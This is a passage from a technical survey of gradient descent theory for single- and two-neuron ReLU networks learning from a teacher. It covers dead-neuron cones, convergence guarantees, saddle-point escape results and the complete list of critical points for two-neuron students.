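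The probability that a random start lands in the cone depends on the cone's width. If the weights and the bias all come from the same Gaussian distribution and R = 1, the student is dead from the start with probability one quarter for d = 1 and about 1 in 200 for d = 10. As R shrinks, the cone widens towards a half-space and the probability approaches one half in any dimension, which is the small-ball failure again. For neurons with one input, *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) derives the probability of an inactive start for more general distributions of weight and bias.

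We can show that the list of critical points is complete using the product ∇L(W)·(W − V). With or without a bias, no input contributes a negative amount to this product. If the student differs from the teacher, almost every input that activates the student contributes a positive amount. So if the student is also active on a positive share of the inputs, the product is positive and the gradient cannot be zero.

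A positive product also means that gradient flow always reduces the distance between a live student and the teacher. Gradient flow can still fail, because its path can enter the cone.

### Starting below the loss of the zero function

All the bad critical points with a well-defined gradient have the same loss, L(0). A student that starts with a lower loss can't reach any of them if its loss never rises. Vardi and colleagues use this to prove that gradient descent converges linearly, meaning that the squared distance to the teacher shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. The proof requires a starting loss of at most L(0) − δ for some δ > 0, inputs of bounded length that don't concentrate in thin slabs, and a small enough step size.

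The proof uses the same overlap argument as the case without a bias, and the margin δ determines how much overlap is guaranteed. If the loss is at most L(0) − δ, the average of ReLU(W·X) ReLU(V·X) is at least δ. With |V| = 1 and inputs X no longer than C, this product never exceeds |W|C², so both neurons are active together with probability at least δ/(|W|C²). On this overlap, each input adds (W·X − V·X)² to ∇L(W)·(W − V). This square is tiny only in a thin slab of inputs where student and teacher nearly agree, and the slab has too little probability to cover the overlap. Gradient descent therefore reduces the distance to the teacher at a definite rate.

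The margin also forces |W| to be at least δ/C². This keeps the student away from the origin, where the gradient changes so abruptly that no fixed step size is safe.

In the one-dimensional example, a student that starts as ReLU(0.3x) has a loss of about 0.0023, well below 0.0104, so gradient descent with a small enough step converges to the teacher. The guaranteed speed is of no practical use, because for this example the formula gives more than 10²³ steps to halve the squared distance. Close to the teacher, gradient descent with a step size of 1 halves it about every hundred steps.

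The student does not need to start below L(0) either. A student that starts as ReLU(x) has a loss of 0.042, four times L(0), and gradient flow still takes it to the teacher. If its boundary drifts towards x = 1, the few inputs that still activate it have labels near 0.5, far above its output, so the gradient moves the boundary back.

As in the case without a bias, small random weights usually give a loss below L(0) if the student's bias starts at zero. The overlap now also depends on the teacher's bias. Vardi and colleagues impose the spread condition on x alone, with a disc of radius α, and require the teacher's offset −b*/|v| to be at most about 0.096α, which allows any positive teacher bias. Training from small random weights and zero bias then reaches the teacher with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω(d)).

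Some such limit is unavoidable. In the example with the thin cap, one can take α = r/2, and the teacher's offset is then just under 2α. The true limit is therefore somewhere between 0.096α and 2α, which differ by a factor of about twenty. The proof also gives little idea of how small the starting weights should be. For standard Gaussian inputs, it requires α ≈ 10.5 to allow a teacher offset of 1, and the permitted starting length is proportional to the density at that distance from the centre, which is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵.

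### A second route for symmetric inputs

Vardi and colleagues also extend the older geometric argument to neurons with a bias. The inputs must have the same distribution in every direction and satisfy the spread condition on a fairly large disc, of radius about 4.5 for a standard Gaussian. The teacher has |v| = 1 and a non-negative bias. If the student also starts with a non-negative bias and |W − V| < 1, gradient descent converges linearly, at a rate that depends on the inputs but not on the starting point. The inputs may be unbounded if their fourth moment is finite.

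Most of the proof shows that the student stays away from the dead cone. The distance to the teacher shrinks as long as the angle between w and v stays away from 180 degrees and the student's offset stays small. The offset could grow large only if w became short while the bias turned negative. Vardi and colleagues show that when w is short, gradient descent raises the bias if it is barely positive and lengthens w if the bias is negative.

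The starting condition is very restrictive. If b* = 0, a random start near the origin meets it with probability close to one half. If b* = 1, the origin is √2 away from V, so a start near the origin fails the condition, and the student's bias has to begin near the value that training is supposed to find.

### Gaussian inputs and nearly dead neurons

Gaussian inputs cover the whole space, so every student with w ≠ 0 is active on some of them. By the argument that completed the list, the gradient at such a student vanishes only if it equals the teacher. The flat cone shrinks to the half-line w = 0, b < 0, which has no volume. The rest of the formerly flat region now has a slope, which becomes exponentially small as the offset grows.

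The one-dimensional example shows how faint. Keep the teacher ReLU(x − 0.5) and the student's start at ReLU(−x), but draw x from a standard Gaussian. The active regions still never meet, and the equation for the offset becomes

ds/dt = φ(s) = e^(−s²/2)/√(2π)

so the boundary moves at a speed equal to the density of the inputs at the boundary. The offset takes about 90 units of time to reach 3 and about 140,000 to reach 5.

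A student with |w| = 1 and an offset of 5 is effectively dead. If its active region doesn't overlap the teacher's, the derivative of the loss with respect to its bias is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. With a step size of 1, a change that small to a bias of −5 is lost to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. With finite data, the gradient is often exactly zero, because about three in four random samples of a million inputs contain none that activates the neuron.

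The same decay keeps the zero function's loss, L(0), small when the teacher has the large offset. For |v| = 1 and Gaussian inputs, L(0) is about 0.038 at a teacher offset of 1, 0.003 at 2 and 0.0001 at 3. Vardi and colleagues can therefore guarantee that, for any fixed tolerance, a suitable small random start in high dimensions very probably leads to the teacher unless the zero function's loss is already within that tolerance. This guarantee is less useful when the teacher's rare large outputs are the ones that matter.

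Nearly dead neurons also occur in practice. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, trained variants of two convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. In layers without skip connections, neurons generally ended up active less than half the time, and this share tended to fall from the first layers to the last. They also analysed a single ReLU neuron and found that dying neurons can converge more slowly, and that this can happen with any weight initialisation.

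### Biased neurons with noisy labels

*Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) drops the assumption, used so far, that a teacher supplies every label exactly. It allows arbitrary labels on Gaussian inputs and compares the student with the best neuron whose weight vector has moderate length and whose bias is within a fixed bound. If OPT is that neuron's loss, ordinary gradient descent from random weights and zero bias reaches a loss of at most a constant multiple of OPT, plus ε, at some point within polynomially many steps. This holds with a constant probability that need not be close to 1.

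Their proof also starts the student below the loss of the zero function, but here the loss measures the student against the best neuron. The gradient has two parts, one from the mismatch with that neuron and one from the errors in the labels. The first part pulls the student toward that neuron with a strength of at least γ|W − V|², for some constant γ, while the second can oppose it by at most about √OPT |W − V|. The student therefore keeps approaching until |W − V| is of order √OPT, where the mismatch adds only a constant multiple of OPT to the loss.

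The result also covers neurons without a bias, so for Gaussian inputs, the square root of OPT in Frei and colleagues' bound for ReLU is a weakness of their proof. The constants are again very loose. The formula for γ raises a bound on the lengths of W and V, biases included, to the power −28, so doubling that bound weakens the guaranteed pull by a factor of more than 200 million.

The bound on the bias matters for more than the proof. With Gaussian inputs and the teacher ReLU(x − 5), changing the label of every negative input from 0 to 0.000005 adds noise whose squared error is less than a thousandth of the zero function's loss. But this noise makes the average of x times the label negative. That average measures how strongly the labels pull towards positive x, and the noise contributes about −2 × 10⁻⁶ to it, while the teacher contributes only 3 × 10⁻⁷. The loss squares the labels, which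 makes small ones negligible, but the pull is linear in them, so tiny errors on half of the inputs can outweigh rare large values.

This example follows one from Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), who explain in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* how the same imbalance can turn a student away from the best direction in higher dimensions. They also prove that if the bias can be arbitrarily negative, no efficient algorithm that uses the labels only through averages of the form E[y f(x)] can guarantee a loss within a constant factor of OPT. This class of algorithms includes many variants of gradient descent on the squared loss. The hard cases all start with a very small loss. For example, when the teacher is ReLU(x − 5), the zero function has a loss of about 10⁻⁸.

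Guo and Vijayaraghavan also give a polynomial-time algorithm that does reach a constant factor for every bias. It first discards all inputs whose labels are smaller than about 1/|b*| and finds the direction in which the remaining inputs are most spread out. Noise with a small total squared error can't produce many labels above that threshold, so this direction roughly matches the teacher's. The algorithm then refines this estimate with steps that resemble gradient descent but reweight the inputs as if the centre of the Gaussian had moved along the student's direction, so that the teacher's boundary is no longer far out in the tail. *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (2025) instead uses smoothing to obtain a constant factor for a broader class of non-decreasing activations.

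## When is gradient descent guaranteed to leave a saddle point?

At a saddle point, unlike with a dead neuron, some small change to the student's weights lowers the loss, but gradient descent may not find it. For the saddle f(x, y) = (x² − y²)/2, we can work out exactly when it does.

The gradient is (x, −y), so gradient flow obeys dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = y, which gives

x(t) = x₀e^(−t), y(t) = y₀e^t

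The run converges to the saddle at the origin only if y₀ = 0. From any other start, |y| reaches 1 at time log(1/|y₀|), so starting ten times closer to the x-axis adds only about 2.3 units of time. If y₀ is uniform between −1 and 1, the escape takes longer than t with probability e^(−t), so the average escape time is 1 unit and about one run in 22,000 takes more than 10. A downward curvature of γ instead of 1 divides all these times by γ, so runs take longer to leave shallow saddles.

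### The stable-manifold argument

Lee and colleagues extend this to strict saddles of smooth functions in any number of dimensions. One step of gradient descent with step size α is the map g(w) = w − α∇f(w). Near a saddle, this map multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector of the Hessian by 1 − αλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is negative, this factor exceeds 1 and the displacement grows with every step.

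In the quadratic example, the points that never leave form the x-axis. For a general function, the centre-stable manifold theorem, a standard result about dynamical systems, shows that all points that stay near the saddle forever lie on a surface. The surface may be curved, but it has at least one dimension fewer than the whole space, so it has no volume.

A run that starts far from the saddle can converge to it only if it lands on this surface after some number of steps. The bad starting points are therefore those that land on the surface after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on. If the step size is small enough, the set of such points for each number of steps has zero volume, and so does the union of these sets.

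The argument needs the following conditions:

- The function is twice continuously differentiable.
- The saddle is strict.
- The gradient is Lipschitz with some constant L, meaning that |∇f(w) − ∇f(w′)| ≤ L|w − w′| for all w and w′.
- The step size is below 1/L.

The last condition prevents a step from collapsing a whole region onto a set of zero volume. If g sent two different points w and w′ to the same place, their difference would equal α(∇f(w) − ∇f(w′)), whose length is at most αL|w − w′|. This is impossible because αL < 1. Longer steps can cause such a collapse. For example, on a slope with loss −x + y²/2, a step size of 1 sends every y to 0. If the quadratic saddle lies at the foot of that slope, gradient descent can reach it from a large set of starting points.

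Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, removed two restrictions from the result of Lee and colleagues. One came from treating saddles one at a time, which works only if there are countably many, whereas networks often have continuous families of them. If the output weights are trainable, doubling a neuron's output weight and halving its weight vector leaves the network's output unchanged, so a saddle usually belongs to a curve of saddles. Panageas and Piliouras prove that the bad starting points have zero volume in this case too.

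They also relax the Lipschitz condition, which even cubic polynomials fail, by requiring it only on an open convex region that gradient descent never leaves. For example, the function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 has unbounded curvature, but its gradient is Lipschitz on the strip |y| < 1.1, and gradient descent started in that strip stays there for any step size below 0.38.

*Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) raises the step-size limit from 1/L towards 2/L, under an extra condition on the points where the Jacobian of the gradient descent step is singular. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers block coordinate descent, mirror descent and other first-order methods. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent avoids strict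 saddles, and connected sets of them, with probability 1.

### What "almost every start" leaves open

"Almost every" means all but a set of zero volume, so the result applies to starts drawn from a probability density. It doesn't apply to a student whose neurons all start with the same weights, because gradient descent gives identical neurons identical updates, so they stay identical.

Avoiding saddles also doesn't guarantee convergence to a local minimum. In the quadratic example, every run that misses the saddle goes off to infinity. Lee and colleagues point out that their theorem is trivially true for a run with no limit. To conclude that a run reaches a local minimum, they need a further assumption. One option is that the critical points are isolated and the weights with loss below any given level form a bounded set. Networks with trainable output weights don't satisfy this, because rescaling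 can make the weights arbitrarily large without changing the loss. Another option is that the run stays bounded and the loss satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality, which limits how flat the surface can be near a critical point and so keeps the total path length finite.

The theorem also does not exclude bad local minima. Sandbrink and colleagues treat exact convergence to a saddle as too unlikely to count, yet many of their student networks end in local minima. A saddle and local minima can be adjacent even in a network with two parameters, such as the student a·ReLU(wx) trained on the single input 1 with label 1. Near a = w = 0, the loss is exactly ½ if w is negative, so the points there are flat local minima. If w is positive, the loss is about ½ − aw, where the product aw is the earlier quadratic saddle rotated by 45 degrees.

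Suppose a small random start is equally likely to point in any direction of the (w, a) plane. Half of the starts have negative w, so the neuron is dead. Another eighth have positive w but a < −w, and the negative output weight drives w to zero before a can change sign. The remaining three eighths reach zero loss. Only the starts with positive w and a = −w lead into the saddle. Gradient flow therefore avoids the saddle from almost every start, but it still fails to reach zero loss from five eighths of them.

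### Exponentially slow escape

The manifold argument doesn't bound how long gradient descent takes to escape a saddle. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, prove that no useful general bound exists. Gradient descent escapes slowly if it starts in an exponentially thin band around the saddle's stable direction, or exponentially far away, but they regard such starts as unnatural, so their main result assumes a start drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ.

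There is a smooth function on which gradient descent passes d saddles in a row. Near the first saddle, the function is −γx₁² + Lx₂². Each step multiplies x₁ by 1 + 2αγ and x₂ by 1 − 2αL, so x₁ grows while x₂ shrinks. At the second saddle, the function decreases along x₂, but gradient descent arrives there with x₂ close to zero. To escape, x₂ has to grow back at the slower rate set by γ. Gradient descent therefore takes at least (L + γ)/γ times as many total steps to escape the second saddle as it took to escape the first.

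This factor compounds from saddle to saddle. Du and colleagues choose L = e and γ = 1, which makes the factor about 3.7, and prove that gradient descent needs more than (e + 1)^(d−1) steps to reach the minimum. That is about 136,000 steps for d = 10 and 69 billion for d = 20. The bound applies to every starting point in the cube from which gradient descent doesn't get stuck permanently. The construction also works for Gaussian starting points if the cube is large enough to contain almost all of the Gaussian's probability.

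The function's minima lie outside the region where training starts, and Du and colleagues left open whether the slowdown persists when the minima lie inside it. The slowdown doesn't require high dimension, since Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, finds exponential escape times for functions of two variables.

These functions were built to make gradient descent slow, so the results can't be used to predict the delay in small ReLU student networks. For example, when Li and colleagues trained a pair of neurons, the delay grew only logarithmically with the dimension.

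### Adding noise

Adding noise to gradient descent removes the exponential delay. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyses perturbed gradient descent, which takes ordinary steps until the gradient is small, shifts the weights by a random vector from a ball of small radius r, and then resumes ordinary steps. If the loss hasn't dropped enough after a set number of these steps, the algorithm stops and returns the point it had reached before the shift.

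At the quadratic saddle, the shift makes |y| roughly r, so the escape takes about log(1/r) units of time however close the run came to the x-axis. On the chain of saddles, shrinkage at earlier saddles no longer slows the escape from later ones. Du and colleagues prove that perturbed gradient descent gets close to a minimum in polynomial time with probability at least 1 − e^(−d). In their simulations with 5 and 10 dimensions, plain gradient descent spent longer at each successive saddle, while the perturbed version spent about the same time at each.

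Jin and colleagues' guarantee holds from any starting point, even one exactly at a saddle, because the randomness comes from the shifts. It requires both the gradient and the Hessian to be Lipschitz, with constants L and ρ. For a small tolerance ε, the algorithm finds a point where the gradient is at most ε long and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −√(ρε). The number of steps is of order

L(f(w₀) − f*)/ε²

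times the fourth power of a logarithm that includes the dimension. Here w₀ is the start and f* the lowest value of the function. Without the logarithmic factor, this is the standard bound for merely reaching a small gradient, so escaping the saddles adds little to it.

The proof bounds the volume of the part of the ball from which descent would stay stuck. This region is a curved band, and it is thin because if two points in the ball differ by at least δr/(2√d) along the direction of most negative curvature, descent escapes from at least one of them. A random shift therefore lands in the band with probability at most about δ. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a similar guarantee for stochastic gradient descent with added noise, where the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁴ if the stochastic gradients are Lipschitz.

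The random choice of training examples also creates noise, but this noise isn't a reliable substitute. It doesn't affect dead neurons, and Lee and colleagues note that it often has too little variance in some directions.

### Where ReLU networks break the conditions

The population gradient of a single neuron changes abruptly near w = 0. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the teacher has length 1 and the student is at right angles to it. In any direction perpendicular to both, the curvature is

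½ − 1/(2π|w|)

This is about −15 at |w| = 0.01 and −159 at |w| = 0.001. No finite L bounds its magnitude, so no step size satisfies the theorem's condition everywhere. One remedy is to restrict the analysis to a region where the weight vectors are not too short, but that requires a proof that training stays there.

In *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points*, Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022) instead change the theorem. Their student network has n ReLU neurons with biases, trainable output weights and a constant added to the output. The inputs are numbers distributed uniformly over an interval, and the target is a straight line. Here the Hessian may not exist at a saddle if some neuron's active region touches the interval only at an endpoint.

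Gradient descent never changes a dead neuron, so Cheridito and colleagues can redefine the gradient for such neurons to make it smooth at the saddle, and their analysis still covers every run that converges there. They also prove a version of the manifold theorem that allows a step to flatten directions at the saddle, provided that the set of points where this happens has zero volume. Together, these results show that gradient descent avoids most of the saddles for almost every step size and starting point.

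For the target f(x) = x on [0, 1], the student's output at a saddle is either a constant or a zigzag around the target with an even number m of evenly spaced kinks. Its squared error is 1/(12(m + 1)⁴), which is 0.083 for the constant (m = 0), 0.0010 for two kinks and 0.00013 for four. Cheridito and colleagues prove that if the number of neurons n is even and a run converges to an error below 1/(12(n − 1)⁴), that error is almost surely zero. Below this threshold, the only possible saddles have n kinks, one for each neuron.

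With two neurons, the threshold is the error of the best constant, so the guarantee is fairly strong. With 100 neurons, the threshold is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the guarantee is almost useless for wide students. The condition also depends on the error at the end of a run, so we can't use it to predict which starting points will succeed. Spurious local minima remain too. Leaving aside neurons whose weight and bias are both zero, these are exactly the networks that output the best constant and in which every neuron is either dead or active only at an endpoint, with an output weight whose sign keeps it from reducing the error.

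### Escape neurons

On a finite dataset, the loss is not differentiable where a neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to an input. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, extend the definition of a critical point to cover these places. They count a point as stationary if the loss does not decrease to first order in any direction. At such a point, the loss has zero slope when an output weight or the length of a weight vector changes, and zero or positive slope when a weight vector turns. For example, y = 0 is a stationary point of |y|, even though |y| has no derivative there.

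For a network with a single output, an escape neuron is a neuron at a stationary point that meets two conditions:

- Its output weight is zero.
- Turning its weight vector slightly in some direction would make its activation correlate with the remaining error.

Turning the weight vector by a small amount s has no effect while the output weight h is zero, and changing h alone does not reduce the loss to first order. Changing both adds a term proportional to hs to the loss, which is again the quadratic saddle. If h and s have the right signs and h is small compared with s, the loss falls in proportion to the square of the distance moved.

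Wu and colleagues prove that a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum. If the network has a single output, they also prove the converse, that a local minimum has no escape neurons. Every saddle of a single-output network therefore has a direction in which the loss falls quadratically, so flat saddles like that of y³ don't occur. These theorems need almost no assumptions about the data, but they describe the loss surface, not where training goes. In the two-parameter network above, the neuron at the origin is an escape neuron, yet gradient descent still fails from most nearby starting points.

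Any path that lowers the loss from a stationary point must change an escape neuron. On finite data, gradient descent therefore can't leave a saddle just by splitting two aligned neurons with nonzero output weights, although it does leave the saddle between two teacher neurons this way in the population loss.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with 50 neurons and five training examples. All parameters started near zero, with a standard deviation of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The loss stayed on a plateau until about epoch 42,000, fell to a second plateau that lasted until about epoch 152,000, and then settled on a third plateau above zero. One group of neurons had turned perpendicular to a training input, so the parameters had been on a crease in the loss.

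Gradient flow keeps |w|² − h² constant for each neuron, where w is its input weight vector and h is its output weight. If the initial weights are tiny, this constant is close to zero, so a neuron with a small output weight also has a short input weight vector. Escape neurons therefore appear as small neurons that are not dead. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, such neurons were present on the first two plateaus but absent on the third, which identifies the third as a local minimum. Small random changes to the final weights never lowered the loss. When they kept the initial directions but raised the standard deviation of the initial weights to 8.75 × 10⁻⁴, the neurons formed four groups instead of two and the loss reached zero.

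### Saddles without negative curvature

The population loss can have saddles that are not strict. *When Both Layers Learn* describes a continuous family of them for the student a₁ReLU(w₁·x) − a₂ReLU(w₂·x), with a₁ and a₂ positive, Gaussian inputs and the linear target v·x. The student is exact when a₁w₁ = v and a₂w₂ = −v, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. But for every c > 0, the gradient also vanishes at

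a₁w₁ = (c + 1)v, a₂w₂ = cv

Both neurons then point along v, and their difference is ReLU(v·x). The student's output is correct where v·x is positive and zero elsewhere. A mirror-image family, with c < −1, fits only the half where v·x is negative.

An example shows how flat these saddles are. Let |v| = 1, a₁ = a₂ = 1 and c = 1, so that w₁ = 2v and w₂ = v, and shift both weight vectors by the same small vector of length δ, perpendicular to v. The shifts cancel wherever both neurons are active, so only a thin wedge of inputs near the boundary contributes to the change in loss. Integrating over that wedge gives a change of about −δ³/(24π), a cubic decrease that does not appear in the Hessian. Under gradient flow with fixed output weights, δ grows at a rate of about δ²/(16π). A run that starts with δ = 0.01 therefore needs about 5,000 units of time to leave, compared with fewer than 5 at the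 quadratic saddle.

On a finite dataset, the wedge is empty once δ is small enough, unless an input lies exactly on the boundary. When it is empty, the loss can't fall, and the same weights are a spurious local minimum. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' criterion, since neither output weight is zero. The stable-manifold argument doesn't guarantee escape in either case.

*When Both Layers Learn* therefore follows the whole path of training. While the weights are small, the student's output is negligible, so the error is almost equal to the target. Averaged over the half-space where each neuron is active, this error pulls w₁ towards v and w₂ towards −v. The two neurons point the same way at the saddles, so training from a small initialization moves away from them. The neurons first align with v and −v, then grow, and finally converge.

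The theorem covers gradient descent that trains both layers and reuses the same finite sample at every step. It requires at least a constant times d examples and starting weights that are small compared with √|v|. After an initial period whose length grows with the logarithm of the inverse starting scale, the squared distance between (a₁w₁, a₂w₂) and (v, −v) shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, up to a constant. The probability of failure is exponentially small in d.

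That probability assumes that the output weights start with opposite signs. If the signs are random, two neurons' signs agree half the time, and in the experiments with two neurons, runs got stuck only in those cases. An output weight that starts larger in magnitude than the length of its neuron's weight vector can't change sign under gradient flow, because |w|² − a² stays constant. The problem is rarer with more neurons, since the probability that all the signs agree is one in eight for four neurons and one in 512 for ten. In a run with four neurons, no single neuron lined up with the target, but the neurons with positive output weights added up to v and those with negative output weights added up to −v.

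## What happens with two neurons?

With two neurons, training can stall near a saddle where both student neurons have the same weight vector, which lies between those of the two teacher neurons. Physicists described this state in the 1990s. Three decades later, Li and colleagues listed every critical point of the two-neuron population loss at which both student weight vectors are nonzero.

### The symmetric plateau

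Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied networks that use the error function, an S-shaped activation, instead of ReLU. Their three-neuron student learned from a three-neuron teacher with orthonormal weight vectors, using each example for only one gradient step. When the input dimension is large, training follows a small set of differential equations for the overlaps, the inner products between weight vectors.

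The three student neurons soon became almost interchangeable, each with the same overlap with every teacher neuron, and the loss stayed near 0.02. The overlaps with the teacher had started as random numbers below 10⁻¹². These differences grew until each student neuron specialised, meaning that it came to match one teacher neuron, and the loss fell to zero. The early part of this change doesn't affect the loss to first order, so the loss stays flat while the escape is under way. For small learning rates, the time on the plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate. It also depends on how unequal the neurons are at the start.

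*On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques* (2019) finds the same plateau for two ReLU student neurons and two teacher neurons. All four overlaps between student and teacher neurons stay near 0.52. Training then escapes along a single unstable direction, which raises each student neuron's overlap with one teacher neuron and lowers its overlap with the other.

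These calculations explain the plateau, but they don't rule out other critical points where training could end for good.

### A conjecture and a partial proof

Tian proved that the plateau corresponds to a saddle for orthonormal ReLU teachers. If all student neurons start with the same weights, pointing along the sum of the teacher vectors, gradient flow converges to this saddle. With two neurons, each student neuron there has an overlap of 0.534 with each teacher neuron. If each student neuron starts closer to its own teacher neuron, by the same amount for every neuron, gradient flow converges to the teacher, however small that amount is. Choosing such a start requires knowing the teacher, so the result doesn't cover random starts.

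Li and colleagues credit Tian with the conjecture that the two-neuron loss has no spurious local minima. In the 2017 paper, Tian conjectured something narrower, an inequality between angles, and found no counterexample on a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 points. If the inequality holds, the teacher plane (the plane containing both teacher vectors) has no critical point where the student vectors point in different directions and are either both inside or both outside the wedge between the teacher vectors. The inequality doesn't settle the case where one student vector is inside the wedge and the other is outside.

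A year later, Wu, Luo and Lee (2018), in *No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network*, reported that all local minima are global. Their abstract mentions no restriction, but *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) describes the result as covering only student vectors of length 1, and Li and colleagues add that the teacher vectors must be orthogonal. The result therefore rules out spurious minima of the unrestricted loss only where both student vectors have length 1. The plateau saddle doesn't meet that condition, since its two vectors have a combined length of about 1.51.

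### The complete list of critical points

Li and colleagues let the student vectors have any length. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the neurons have no biases, all output weights are 1, and the two teacher vectors have length 1 and an angle α of at most 90 degrees between them. Let e₁ be the unit vector along the bisector of the teacher vectors, and e₂ the unit vector at right angles to it in the teacher plane. Then

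v₁ = cos(α/2) e₁ + sin(α/2) e₂

v₂ = cos(α/2) e₁ − sin(α/2) e₂

The list also uses two lengths:

r₊ = (2/π)((π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2))

r₋ = (2/π)(sin(α/2) − (α/2) cos(α/2))

If both student vectors are nonzero, they are at a critical point exactly when one of the following holds, up to swapping the two neurons:

- The student equals the teacher: w₁ = v₁ and w₂ = v₂.
- Both vectors point along e₁, and their lengths add up to r₊.
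- Both vectors point along −e₁, and their lengths add up to r₋.
- One vector is r₊e₁ and the other is −r₋e₁.
- The input has at least three dimensions, and the vectors are mirror images on either side of the teacher plane. They are w₁ = r(cos κ e₁ + sin κ ξ) and w₂ = r(cos κ e₁ − sin κ ξ), where ξ is any unit vector perpendicular to the plane and α determines r and κ.

Every point on the list except the teacher is a strict saddle.

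When both vectors point along e₁, the student computes the same function as the best single neuron, which has length r₊. Moving length from one vector to the other doesn't change the output, so these saddles form a continuous line. The mirror-image saddles also form a continuous family if d is at least 4, because ξ can then rotate around the teacher plane.

For orthogonal teachers, r₊ is about 1.511 and r₋ is about 0.097. A student that outputs zero has a loss of 0.659. The loss is 0.089 when both student vectors point along e₁ and 0.657 when both point along −e₁, where the teacher is barely active. It is 0.086 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is 0.074 at the mirror-image saddles, where the student vectors are about 0.85 long and tilt 29 degrees out of the teacher plane.

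The list leaves out points where a student vector is zero, because the loss isn't differentiable there. These points aren't local minima either. If w₂ = 0 and w₁ ≠ 0, moving w₂ slightly in the direction opposite w₁ makes the second neuron active only on inputs where the first is inactive. The teacher's output is positive on some of those inputs and never negative, so a small enough w₂ lowers the loss. If both vectors are zero, a small step towards either teacher vector also lowers the loss. The population loss in this setting therefore has no spurious local minima.

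### How the proof works

At a critical point, the forces on each student neuron must balance. For the first neuron, the condition is

(π − θ₁)v₁ + (π − θ₂)v₂ + a₁u₁ − (π − γ)w₂ = 0

where θ₁ and θ₂ are its angles to the two teacher vectors, γ is its angle to the other student vector, u₁ is the unit vector along w₁ and a₁ is a number. The first two terms are the pull of the teacher, and the last is the push from the other student neuron. The second neuron satisfies the same condition with the roles reversed.

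Li and colleagues first reduce the problem to three dimensions. The teacher terms in the gradient lie in the teacher plane, so only the student terms have components outside it. At a critical point these components must cancel, which requires the parts of w₁ and w₂ outside the plane to be parallel. All four weight vectors therefore fit into the teacher plane plus one extra dimension.

Next, they show that if either student vector leaves the teacher plane, neither has a component along e₂. In this case, the balance conditions make the teacher's pulls on the two neurons parallel, so either both neurons lean towards the same teacher vector or neither leans. The conditions also make w₂ a combination of the pull on w₁ and a negative multiple of w₁. The pull on a leaning neuron always points closer to the bisector than the neuron does, so subtracting some of w₁ makes w₂ lean less than the pull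 on w₁. But the pull on w₂ has the same direction as the pull on w₁, so it would lean more than w₂, which is impossible. Therefore, neither neuron can lean.

Two problems in a plane remain. In the plane of e₁ and ξ, a long inequality shows that the student vectors must be mirror images of each other. The balance conditions then reduce to one equation for the tilt κ, and this equation has exactly one solution.

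In the teacher plane, the teacher's pull always turns a neuron towards the bisector. If the student vectors are parallel or opposite, neither pushes the other sideways, so both must lie along the bisector line. This gives the saddles along e₁ and −e₁. If they aren't parallel or opposite, each has to push the other away from the bisector, which is possible only if they lie on opposite sides of it. Li and colleagues divide these positions into four cases and find that only the teacher itself satisfies all the conditions. In two of the cases, one student vector is inside the teacher's wedge and the other is outside, which Tian's analysis left open.

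Finally, they find a direction of negative curvature at each remaining point. In most cases, it moves the two neurons in opposite directions along e₂.

### Why both neurons turn to the bisector first

Every saddle on the list has unstable directions, but training from small weights still approaches one of them. When the student vectors are short, the loss is approximately

L(0) − E[f(x) ReLU(w₁·x)] − E[f(x) ReLU(w₂·x)]

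where f(x) is the teacher's output. The product of the two student neurons' outputs is much smaller and drops out. Each neuron then moves as if the other didn't exist, and both increase the same quantity, their correlation with the teacher. Li and colleagues prove that, among vectors of a given length, the one along the bisector has the highest correlation. A similar result holds for wider networks. If all pairs of teacher vectors have the same angle of at most 90 degrees, the correlation is highest for every student neuron along the average of the teacher vectors.

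The Hermite expansion of the teacher explains why the split comes later. Hermite polynomials are a standard set of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. The first two after the constant are h₁(z) = z and h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2. Writing z₁ = e₁·x and z₂ = e₂·x, the teacher's output is

ReLU(cos(α/2) z₁ + sin(α/2) z₂) + ReLU(cos(α/2) z₁ − sin(α/2) z₂)

Changing the sign of z₂ swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged, so the expansion has no term linear in z₂, not even one multiplied by a function of z₁. The term h₁(z₁) has coefficient cos(α/2), which is 0.71 for orthogonal teachers. The coordinate z₂ first appears on its own in h₂(z₂), whose coefficient is sin²(α/2)/√π, or 0.28 for orthogonal teachers.

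Leap complexity measures this difference. If we add the relevant directions one at a time, each direction's leap is the lowest degree at which it enters the expansion, and the function's leap is the largest of these. Here the bisector has leap 1 and e₂ has leap 2, so the teacher has leap 2.

The linear term pulls a small neuron towards e₁ whatever its direction. The quadratic term pulls it along e₂ only in proportion to its existing component in that direction, which is about 1/√d of its length for a random vector in d dimensions. The pull towards e₁, the bisector, is therefore much stronger at first.

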